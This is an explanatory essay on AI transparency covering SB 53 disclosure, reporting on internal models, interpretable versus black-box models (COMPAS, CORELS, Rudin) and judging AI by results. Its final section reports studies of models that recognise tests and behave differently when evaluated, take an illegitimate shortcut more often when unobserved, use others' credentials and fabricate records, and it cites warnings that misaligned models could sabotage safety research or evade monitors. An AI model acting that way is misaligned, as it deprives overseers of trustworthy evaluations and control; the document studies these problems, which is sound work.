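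SB 53 would not solve this, because a developer can justify changing its framework without saying exactly what changed. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, or publish a marked-up copy of the old text. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. In the revision that Zhu traced, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the written summaries missed two. Marked-up copies take almost no effort to produce, since any word processor can compare two documents.

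### Models that only the developer uses

A report published when a model is released comes late if the developer has already been using the model for months. Developers increasingly have their most capable models write code, run experiments and generate training data for the next generation. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could manipulate safety research, plant vulnerabilities in code or poison its successors' training data. SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of such risks to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but does not specify what information about the models the summaries must include.

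Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions in four groups, drawn from earlier research and from what developers already put in system cards. They have not tested the list with a developer or a regulator.

- Capabilities: how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests relevant to automating AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing they use.
- Usage: which tasks the models do, and for how long they work without a human steering them.
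- Safety mitigations: how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to fool its own monitoring.
- Governance: who has access, which uses the company prohibits, and what it does when a model behaves worryingly.

For companies that find this too much, the proposal singles out four questions. Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond? How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models? What safety measures are in place? What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review? The last would be especially informative if developers answered it regularly, because outsiders could see from a sharp fall between quarters that people were checking less of the work on the next model.

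Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's internal use of AI changes significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted outside evaluators would get the details. Some developers already publish parts of this information. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run, and Anthropic has reported that its staff became four times as productive on average with its Mythos Preview model.

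### Trade secrets, security and paperwork

Companies most often object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Anthropic cited competition and intellectual property for 27 of the index's 100 indicators. Google argues that figures for computing power, combined with a description of a model's architecture and training data, could reveal its approach to competitors. Supporters of disclosure can answer that SB 53 already allows for trade secrets. A developer may black them out in its published documents if it describes what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keeps the full version for five years. IBM and Writer also published what their models cost, about $10 million and $7 to $8 million respectively.

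Leading models cost far more than those of IBM and Writer, so OpenAI or Google may have more to lose from publishing such figures. But this objection does not apply to everything that companies leave out. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, do not explain whether or how a user's data will be removed from the training data if the user asks for its deletion. A competitor would probably gain little from that information.

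Security is a better reason for secrecy in some cases. Google warns that details about training data could help people poison it, and that technical figures could help them reverse-engineer a model. Yet eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their weights from theft in enough detail to earn the point, and Wan and colleagues think this reduced their security little or not at all. Charnock and colleagues say developers can generally publish their methods for training a model to behave well, but would give detailed descriptions of the systems that catch violations only to regulators and trusted evaluators. An attacker or a misaligned model could use those details to evade monitoring. This restriction is sensible, but the public has to trust that the regulators and evaluators understand what they receive.

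Charnock and colleagues also see a risk that disclosure could speed up a race. If one company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its competitors may do the same. They suggest publishing rough figures and keeping precise ones confidential.

Disclosures can also be selective or false. The index awards points for publishing information, so a company could get the same point for a wrong figure as for the right one. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and with reasonable grounds. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because people can later use their written reports against them. This argument is weak for internal models, since a written record deters lying only if somebody might find out the truth. Charnock and colleagues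 concede that outsiders cannot confirm a report without access to the models and the systems around them. In 2026 the evaluation organisation METR got such access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so checking is possible, at least when companies agree to it.

A duty to publish may discourage companies from looking for problems, because they would have to reveal what they found. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidential reviews as a remedy, which gives up some of the benefit to the public. A law can also require testing, so that developers cannot avoid bad results by skipping the tests.

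Finally, disclosure may produce paperwork that nobody uses. Only a minority of end-users in the survey by Smith and colleagues knew of system cards. Some of what SB 53 requires, such as the languages a model supports, is information any company would advertise anyway. Charnock and colleagues also don't estimate what their reports would cost, though they expect most of the work to come at the start.

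Supporters can reply that a few careful readers are enough. Zhu could trace the changes in safety frameworks only because developers had published them, and business customers have practical reasons to read about a model they are about to build on. Asking for specific facts also seems to lead companies to disclose some of them. Wan and colleagues cite a study of 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration, including one to protect their models' weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing on how they were doing this. The 2025 index, which covers a different group of companies, found such information from eight of 13, partly because the researchers' questions led some to disclose it for the first time. The reply is much weaker for vague statements, such as the claim that a language model is capable of "text generation", which earned points in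 earlier editions of the index.

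## The case for replacing black boxes with interpretable models

Publishing a model that nobody can understand does little for the people it is used to judge. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, therefore wants courts, hospitals and lenders to stop using such models wherever an interpretable one predicts equally well. She first made this argument about high-stakes decisions in 2018 and published it in a journal in 2019. It is strongest when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age, income and past arrests.

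Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes are unreliable and that black boxes are rarely needed. The second claim matters more, because if a hospital had no accurate alternative to a black box, a flawed explanation might still be better than none.

### Why a simpler explanation is sometimes wrong

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation that matched a model completely would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases.

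Suppose a bank uses a black box to decide 1,000 loan applications, and a simpler model built to explain it matches its decisions on 90% of them. For the other 100 applicants, the explanation supports the opposite of the decision they got. Even for the 900 whose decisions match, it may give the wrong reasons.

In the same example, the bank may not need the black box at all. Suppose the black box correctly predicts for 800 of the 1,000 applicants whether they will repay. The two models disagree on 100 applicants, and exactly one model is right in each of these cases. If the black box is right in all 100, the simple model is correct for only 700 applicants overall. If each model is right in 50, the simple model is also correct for 800, and the bank could have used it from the start instead of the black box.

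Rudin concludes that people who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the black box either. The arithmetic alone does not support this conclusion, since a hospital might trust a model because it did well in trials. But an applicant who gets only the explanation cannot check whether it gives the real reasons for the decision.

### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the secret score used in American bail and parole decisions. She compares it with three rules that CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida, which use only a person's age, sex and number of prior offences. A judge goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. The first rule predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, so a man with no record is predicted to be arrested if he is 20 but not if he is 21. COMPAS was no more accurate on the same data, even though the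 rules look crude. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) made the comparison in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, using the records that ProPublica had analysed. They used ten-fold cross-validation, so each rule list was tested on records it had not been learned from. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%.

A difference of half a percentage point is too small to show that the rules are better, and both methods made wrong predictions for about a third of the people. Both also had similar gaps in error rates between racial groups, so a readable model is not necessarily fair. Rudin claims only that bias is much easier to detect and debate in a readable model.

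Rudin also worries about errors in the input. COMPAS requires more than 130 facts about a person. If 1% of the entries contain a typing error, and the errors are independent, the chance that a form contains at least one is

1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73%.

If each fact independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among the three facts in the rule list is 1 − 0.99^3 ≈ 3%. An error matters only if it changes the score, but Rudin cites cases in which typing errors decided the outcome of a bail hearing. A defendant can also check three facts himself. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

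If three rules do as well as COMPAS, why do courts pay for it? Rudin answers that nobody has found a way to make money from three published rules. A company that sells predictions has a reason to keep its model secret, and also to keep it complicated, because others can reverse-engineer a simple one. The company also loses nothing if an error in a score makes a prisoner serve extra years. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter, whose model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when several other models rated it as dangerous. Because BreezoMeter's model is secret, outsiders cannot find out what went wrong.

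Companies also defend secrecy by saying that people would game a published formula. This was SCHUFA's official reason for keeping its old formula secret. Rudin replies that a well-designed credit score should improve only when someone becomes a better risk. This is plausible for paying off debts, but less so for factors that only correlate with good credit, such as the age of a credit card.

### How CORELS finds the rules

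Finding a short and accurate list is harder than training a black box. CORELS assigns every possible list a score and looks for the lowest:

score = share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The penalty for each rule is λ. With λ = 0.01, a list of three rules that gets 33% of cases wrong scores 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. A fourth rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by more than one percentage point.

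Trying every list could take too long, even for a fairly small data set, so the algorithm discards many lists at once. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.36, and the first five rules of another list already get 32% of all cases wrong. Later rules cannot correct these errors, because the first rule that applies to a person determines the prediction. Every list that begins with these five rules will score at least 0.32 + 0.05 = 0.37, so the algorithm can skip them all. When the same rules in a different order cover the same people, it continues only with the most accurate order.

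Once CORELS has examined or ruled out every list, it has proved that none scores lower than the best one it found. Angelino and colleagues report that it generally finds the best list within seconds and completes the proof within about ten minutes. The proof applies only to the training data and to lists built from the conditions the researchers supplied, so a different kind of model could still do better.

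Angelino and colleagues, who include Rudin, also warn against using these models to make policy. The rules predict arrests without identifying their causes, and they ignore the consequences of errors in either direction. The comparison with COMPAS shows that courts do not need a secret formula to reach 66% accuracy, but it leaves open whether that is accurate enough to decide who goes to jail.

### Why many models can be equally accurate

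It may look like a coincidence that three rules can match a score with more than 130 inputs. Rudin thinks such matches are common, because of what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Many data sets allow a large number of different models with nearly the same accuracy. The *Rashomon set* contains every model f in a chosen family F whose error is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest:

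Rashomon set = { f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + ε }

If the best model gets 33% of cases wrong and the tolerance is one percentage point, every model in the family that gets at most 34% wrong belongs to the set.

A large Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data about equally well, probably contains a simple model. For example, when a wavy curve is drawn through widely scattered points, many nearby curves fit about as well, and some of them are smoother. Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) that simpler accurate models exist under certain assumptions. A large Rashomon set does not always contain a simple model, and even when it does, that model may be hard to find.

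Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes large Rashomon sets to noise in the data. Data are noisy when the known facts do not determine the outcome. For example, police may rearrest one of two people with the same age and criminal record but not the other. On such data, a complicated model fits chance patterns in the training set and does worse on new cases. The analyst must then choose among simpler models, and a larger share of these are about equally good.

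Rudin's claim that accuracy and simplicity do not conflict covers only noisy problems. She counts image recognition and language as non-noisy, since a photograph that contains a chair, for example, always contains a chair, and she accepts that very complex networks dominate in both fields.

In an early example, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Rudin considers this result the norm, though Breiman thought it was an exception.

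The theory also explains why imitating a black box can reduce accuracy even where replacing it does not. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin wrote with colleagues, makes this point about explaining a model already chosen. Real outcomes are noisy, so many models fit them about equally well. The black box's answers are fixed, so fewer simple models can match them closely.

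### What an additive model showed about asthma

Rudin's idea of a simple model includes more than short lists of rules. A *generalised additive model* adds up a separate contribution from each fact. For a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, it might look like this:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(asthma) + …

Each f can be a curve of any shape, so the risk can stay level until middle age and then rise steeply. A doctor can look at each curve on its own.

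*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) shows how useful interpretable models can be. In an earlier project, researchers had trained several models on the records of pneumonia patients to help hospitals decide whom to admit. One model learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Asthma patients in the data were less likely to die than other patients because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld that care from patients with asthma.

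The most accurate model in that project was a neural network, but the researchers did not use it on patients because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues later built also associated asthma with lower risk, but the effect was a single term that doctors could notice and remove.

Ordinary testing would have missed the problem. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so the prediction that those with asthma were less likely to die was correct. The additive model had the same problem, and someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to look at the model to find it.

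Rudin had a similar experience when predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records dating back to the 19th century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But the power company's engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped the researchers find errors in the data and false assumptions. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

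### A ban or a duty to compare

Rudin makes two policy proposals. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task.

| | Strict proposal | Weaker proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital that wants a program to predict which patients will get worse | Could use a black box only if no readable model predicts equally well | Could use the black box, but would see the accuracy of readable models next to it |
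| A court that uses COMPAS | Would probably have to give it up, if the Broward County results hold for its own defendants | Could keep it, but would have to defend a secret score that does no better than three rules |

The strict proposal would hold companies that sell black boxes accountable if an equally accurate readable model existed. But a company cannot prove that no such model exists, since even CORELS provides a proof for only one kind of model. The law would also have to specify how small a difference counts as equal performance and whose data are used to measure it. Rudin suggests paying developers of interpretable models a lump sum and releasing the models to the public. She concedes that a ban could drive companies away from useful work if governments applied it too broadly.

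The weaker proposal avoids most of these problems but depends on an honest comparison. A company could build a poor rule list, report that its black box beat it, and still comply with the law. Rudin expects fear of criticism to discourage this. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, give a reason to require companies to try several methods. They tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found no stable ranking for classification, which means sorting cases into groups such as "will repay" and "will not". A company that tried only one method could easily miss the best one. Methods designed to produce very small models also took much longer to train, so a serious comparison would take longer.

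### Comparisons on tables in 2025 and 2026

Several comparisons support Rudin's position on tabular data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) evaluated additive models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, and Billa and colleagues describe the results as strong evidence against a trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of 16 pharmaceutical classification tasks in which black boxes had a limited advantage in accuracy. It also reviews a study of public policy decisions that found no direct trade-off, but also found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. An organisation should therefore check that people understand the model it chooses.

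A larger and more recent comparison is less favourable. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, picked 51 data sets from 1,053 candidates to represent real prediction tasks and set up a public leaderboard. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reprint its results for 99 entries in a report on their own model. The entries include the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model that learns its curves from many small decision trees and can include terms for pairs of facts. They also include LightGBM, a black box that adds up the answers of many larger trees, and tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. These networks use the known cases in a new table to predict the rest without further training.

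The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A method with rating A should beat one with rating B on this share of data sets:

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

| Method, in its best setting | Elo rating | How often the EBM should beat it | How much lower the best method's error is, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 2% | 4% |
| LightGBM (black box of trees) | 1,410 | 29% | 17% |
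| EBM (interpretable) | 1,254 | – | 21% |
| Linear model (interpretable) | 988 | 82% | 34% |

The EBM does much better than the linear model, which supports Rudin's point that critics of simple models often consider only the simplest ones. The EBM usually does slightly worse than LightGBM. That gap is wider on the 13 data sets where the task is to predict a number, such as a price, than for classification, which includes bail and loan decisions.

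The foundation models are a bigger problem for Rudin's argument. In 2025 she wrote that complex networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they cannot. Yet foundation models take the top places on this leaderboard, well ahead of the EBM. The average combines noisy data sets with others, so the EBM may still do just as well on many tables. Erickson and colleagues also note that they did not improve the data before testing the methods, and doing so could change the ranking. Rudin expects interpretable models to help most with improving data, but an analyst could use one for that and then use a black box on the improved data.

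One reason additive models can be less accurate is that facts can interact. Two drugs may each be harmless alone but dangerous together, and a model with a separate curve for each drug cannot represent this. An EBM can add a term for the pair, but combinations of many facts remain difficult. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where such combinations dominate, but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

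Some researchers try to make the stronger models more readable instead. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a system that predicts with a weighted average of known cases and shows the weight of each. It reached 82.88% accuracy on 55 data sets, within 0.2% of the black box it was based on. A doctor could see which earlier patients counted towards a prediction and by how much. But a deep network still determines which patients are similar, without showing why.

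The neural network for tabular data in *XNNTab* (2025) matched a leading black box on some data sets and did slightly worse on others. Such results come from the people who built the models. Rudin warns that machine-learning researchers tend to report comparisons that favor their own methods, and her warning applies to interpretable models too.

### Images and language models

Rule lists do not suit images, so Rudin proposes a different kind of interpretable model for them. She and her colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photo with parts of training photos. It might find that the bird's head and throat resemble those of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It then adds up the weighted similarities for each species and chooses the species with the highest total. The comparisons it displays are therefore part of the computation, not an explanation produced afterwards.

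Rudin reported in 2019 that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were derived from, which is a weaker result than matching the best image models. Their first layers are also still an ordinary neural network, so a viewer can see which two patches of feathers the network treats as similar but not why.

The strict proposal would currently change little for large language models, because no interpretable model writes text equally well. The theory does not predict one either, since it requires both noise and simple models that can come close to the complicated ones. Rudin counts language as non-noisy, which is debatable because many different words can continue the same sentence. But even if language is noisy, the second condition fails because no short list of rules comes close to a modern chatbot.

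Her argument does apply to some tasks people give language models. A court that asked a chatbot to rate the risk of another arrest would be using a black box for a task on which three rules already perform as well as a commercial score. A hospital could use a language model to extract facts from doctors' notes and then combine them with a simple points system. Doctors could check the facts against the notes and see how the points produced the score, even without understanding how the language model worked.

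A few researchers have tried to build language models that are interpretable by design. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that gives each word several fixed "senses", lists of numbers that each make certain next words more likely. The model adds up the senses of the words so far, with weights that depend on the context. Researchers can inspect a sense and turn it down, for example to weaken the link between a profession and one gender. However, the weights come from an ordinary neural network, which remains a black box.

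In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which almost all weights are zero, so each unit has only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark, they could trace the computation through a small number of units. They had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while large language models have billions.

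## The case for judging AI by results rather than by its workings

No interpretable model can yet do what a chatbot does, and on some tabular datasets a black box is slightly more accurate than any interpretable alternative. In these cases, anyone who insists on understanding the model must accept worse answers or none. Several philosophers think understanding is not worth that loss. They would judge an AI system roughly as a regulator judges a drug, by whether it works, how often it fails, and which uses it has been tested for.

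### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. For half a century they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods, though its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on their experience that the drug helped patients, and London thinks a hospital can rely on a well-tested program in the same way.

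London adds that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep the cancer from coming back, until clinical trials disproved it. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took it developed more cancer and died more often. The theories behind new drugs also have a poor record, since roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

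Under London's demanding standard, regulators would approve a program only for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers would test it on several data sets, look for circumstances in which its accuracy breaks down, and compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes. Hospitals would keep checking it after they began using it. Meeting this standard requires extensive auditability but not interpretability.

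When a program has passed such tests, London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because the lost accuracy leads to missed diagnoses. Rudin would answer that simpler models are often just as accurate on tabular data. London's argument is therefore strongest for scans and other images, where neural networks dominate.

London also draws a different lesson from the pneumonia model that linked asthma with a lower risk of death. He considers its predictions correct for patients who receive the usual care, so the mistake would have been to use them to decide whom to send home. Every patient's outcome reflected the treatment they had received, so removing the asthma term corrects one visible distortion but may leave others. London concludes that people need to understand what their data can support, and that a readable model may mislead them into treating its associations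 as causes.

The criticism is fair, but a hospital that knows its data reflect past treatment can still fail to think of asthma. The kind of trial London wants would probably have exposed the problem too, though perhaps only after the hospital had sent some asthma patients home.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that other means can often achieve the aims behind interpretability. For example, someone who suspects that a bank's model discriminates by sex can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the decisions. This works well when somebody already has a suspicion to test, but few people would have thought to test whether a pneumonia detector was using the word "portable" in the corner of an x-ray.

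### Whether people are any easier to see through

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold AI to a standard that human decision-makers do not meet. They review evidence that much human decision-making also has transparency problems. The reasons a judge gives for refusing bail may not be what led her to that decision.

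Zerilli and colleagues still want automated decisions to come with reasons like those people give one another. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the "intentional stance". We explain what someone did by what she believed and wanted, without describing her neurons. On this view, a bank could tell an applicant that the program judged her income too low for the repayments, without having to show her the program's weights.

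Judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision they make. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. If that is right, part of the demand for transparent AI comes from people overestimating how well they understand human decisions.

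In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill lays out the reasoning of Zerilli and colleagues in order to reject it. By Hill's account, they argue that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, so the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken.

The second step is doubtful even if the first is true, since two equally opaque decision-makers may both be too opaque. Courts also have checks on human judges, such as appeals and written judgments, that nobody has yet built for most algorithms. And a lender that uses one model for all its customers repeats any error across all of them, while the errors of a thousand loan officers partly cancel out. Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, where they specify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people.

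But London also draws support from the comparison with people, pointing out that a program's accuracy is much easier to measure than a doctor's. An auditor can run a model on the same 10,000 cases twice, but could not realistically ask a judge to do the same.

### What people do with a transparent model

Transparency can itself be judged by results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people that tested whether seeing how a model works leads to better decisions.

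Participants estimated the sale prices of New York flats. In the first experiment, one group had no model, and the others had a simple additive formula to help them. The formula used either two facts, the floor area and the number of bathrooms, or eight. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone with a model saw the same flats and predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

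For each flat, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw the prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated two differences:

simulation error = | model's prediction − participant's guess of that prediction |

deviation = | model's prediction − participant's own estimate of the price |

A low simulation error means the participant could anticipate the model. A small deviation from the model was usually wise on ordinary flats, because the model was more accurate than the participants, but a large one was wise on a few odd flats. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom.

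| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Did people who saw the formula correct the model less on the three-bathroom flat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Cut prices to a tenth, closer to the US average | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Asked for people's own estimates before introducing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Warned some people that the flat was unusual | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

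People who saw the two-fact formula were clearly better at predicting the model's output. On ordinary flats, they did not follow the model more closely than people with the eight-fact black box followed theirs, although in the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in it. That experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. People with a model did better on ordinary flats than people without one, whether or not they saw the formula, but they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

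Seeing the formula made people's estimates worse for the flat with three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload was the cause, and that people busy with the numbers overlooked how strange the flat was. The fourth experiment supports this, since a warning removed the difference. A later analysis of the first two experiments also supports it, since people who saw all eight parts of the formula did worst at anticipating the model, following it and estimating prices.

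The participants were laypeople recruited online, and the model was a price formula. A judge with three rules about age and prior offences might do better, because there is much less to read. The researchers themselves benefited from transparency, since they could construct the odd flats by seeing in the formula how much a bathroom added to the price. Transparency helped people looking for the model's weaknesses but hindered those working through a list of cases. That is a good reason to let experts read the formula before anyone uses it, but a weaker reason to show it to judges deciding cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the details until the user asks for them, flagging unusual cases, and having people make their own estimate first.

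### What a trial can miss

Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model will work in new conditions or that doctors will make good decisions with it. A trial covers the conditions in which researchers ran it. If nobody knows which features of a scan a program relies on, nobody can say in advance whether it will work at a hospital with different machines. London proposes testing it in more places, which helps with the differences that testers think of.

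A good average can also hide the people for whom a system fails. Suppose doctors diagnose 90% of patients correctly, whether or not they have a certain rare condition. In a trial with 1,000 patients, a new program is right for 96% of the 950 without the condition and 60% of the 50 who have it:

0.96 × 950 + 0.60 × 50 = 912 + 30 = 942

The program scores about four percentage points higher overall in the trial, but wrong diagnoses among patients with the rare condition rise from 5 to 20. Researchers can report separate results only for groups they thought to record, and the estimate from a group of 50 patients is rough.

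An accuracy rate also doesn't help someone contest a decision. A defendant who learns that COMPAS is right about two-thirds of the time still doesn't know whether a clerk mistyped his prior offences, or whether such an error would have changed his score. Judging by results suits a patient who mainly wants the right diagnosis much better than it suits a person facing jail, who also needs grounds to challenge the decision.

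*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. That distinction makes sense if doctors will catch the errors of programs that only advise them. The experiments with flats give some reason to doubt that they will. When the model overpriced a one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms, people who had its help made worse estimates than people who had no model.

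### Models that recognise a test

Judging a system by its results requires that it behave the same way in tests as in use. Aspirin works the same way in a trial as outside one, but a language model may detect from a test's content that it is being tested. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use when asked. It used 746 records of chats and of longer tasks such as coding, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, such as whether the record's purpose was to get a task done or to measure performance. The score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

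The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition. The newest model did best in each of the three closed-model families (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI). The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

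The exact scores depend on the sample, because the real-use records came from public sources and the models rated some chatbots' writing as more test-like than others'. Li and colleagues also measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether they do so unprompted and act on it. Some models evidently do, since *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

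*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a November 2026 study at OpenAI, compared how six models acted in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, although one would expect models to behave better when they notice one. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. It also reports that the test was about respecting warnings and that the real cases came from anonymised Codex records. The models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

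The models' success depended on what they thought the test was about. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen checked this with an experiment, telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose substantially raised its success rate and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it. Test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, so the size of the gaps is uncertain.

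A small experiment on Anthropic's models suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the blogger peralice (2026), describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and tested a single line in a single artificial task, and the post calls its findings "very tentative". If the result holds, evaluators cannot correct all test scores in the same direction, because awareness of being tested makes some models look worse than they are and others better.

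Developers have not yet published enough to settle how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model was treating an audit as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that the wording is confusing and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The figures also come from a judge model's reading of internal signals, so their accuracy depends on those tools.

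Test scores still have some use. According to Infobae, OpenAI keeps fixed tests for comparing models and spotting setbacks. Even these comparisons can mislead, though, when the gap between performance in tests and in use is 10 points for one model and 37 for another. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds monitoring during training and use, as well as adversarial audits. Infobae reports that the audits found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Such findings can reasonably count as evidence for someone who wants to judge AI by results.

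But watching a model in use reveals its failures only after it has begun to affect people, whereas a drug trial is supposed to find a drug's failures before it goes on sale. For language models that act on their own, evaluation awareness therefore takes away much of what makes London's standard attractive. Evaluators may also have to examine a model's workings to find out whether its results can be trusted, so judging AI by results would still partly depend on the inspection it was meant to avoid. Li and colleagues point out that asking a model whether it recognises a test relies on an honest answer, while methods that read its activations do not.

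The problem is smaller for narrow tasks. A hospital that uses a language model to extract facts from doctors' notes can test it on real notes in the system where it will run, so there are few signs that it is a test. Simulations of longer tasks are harder to disguise. Infobae reports that OpenAI found models can detect a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

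Evaluation awareness is not an objection to judging a fixed credit score by its results. A regulator who enters 1,000 invented customers into SCHUFA's formula gets the same scores that 1,000 real customers with the same data would get. A test may still miss a group of customers, and a customer may still want reasons for their score.

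## Can a black-box decision be explained to the person it affects?

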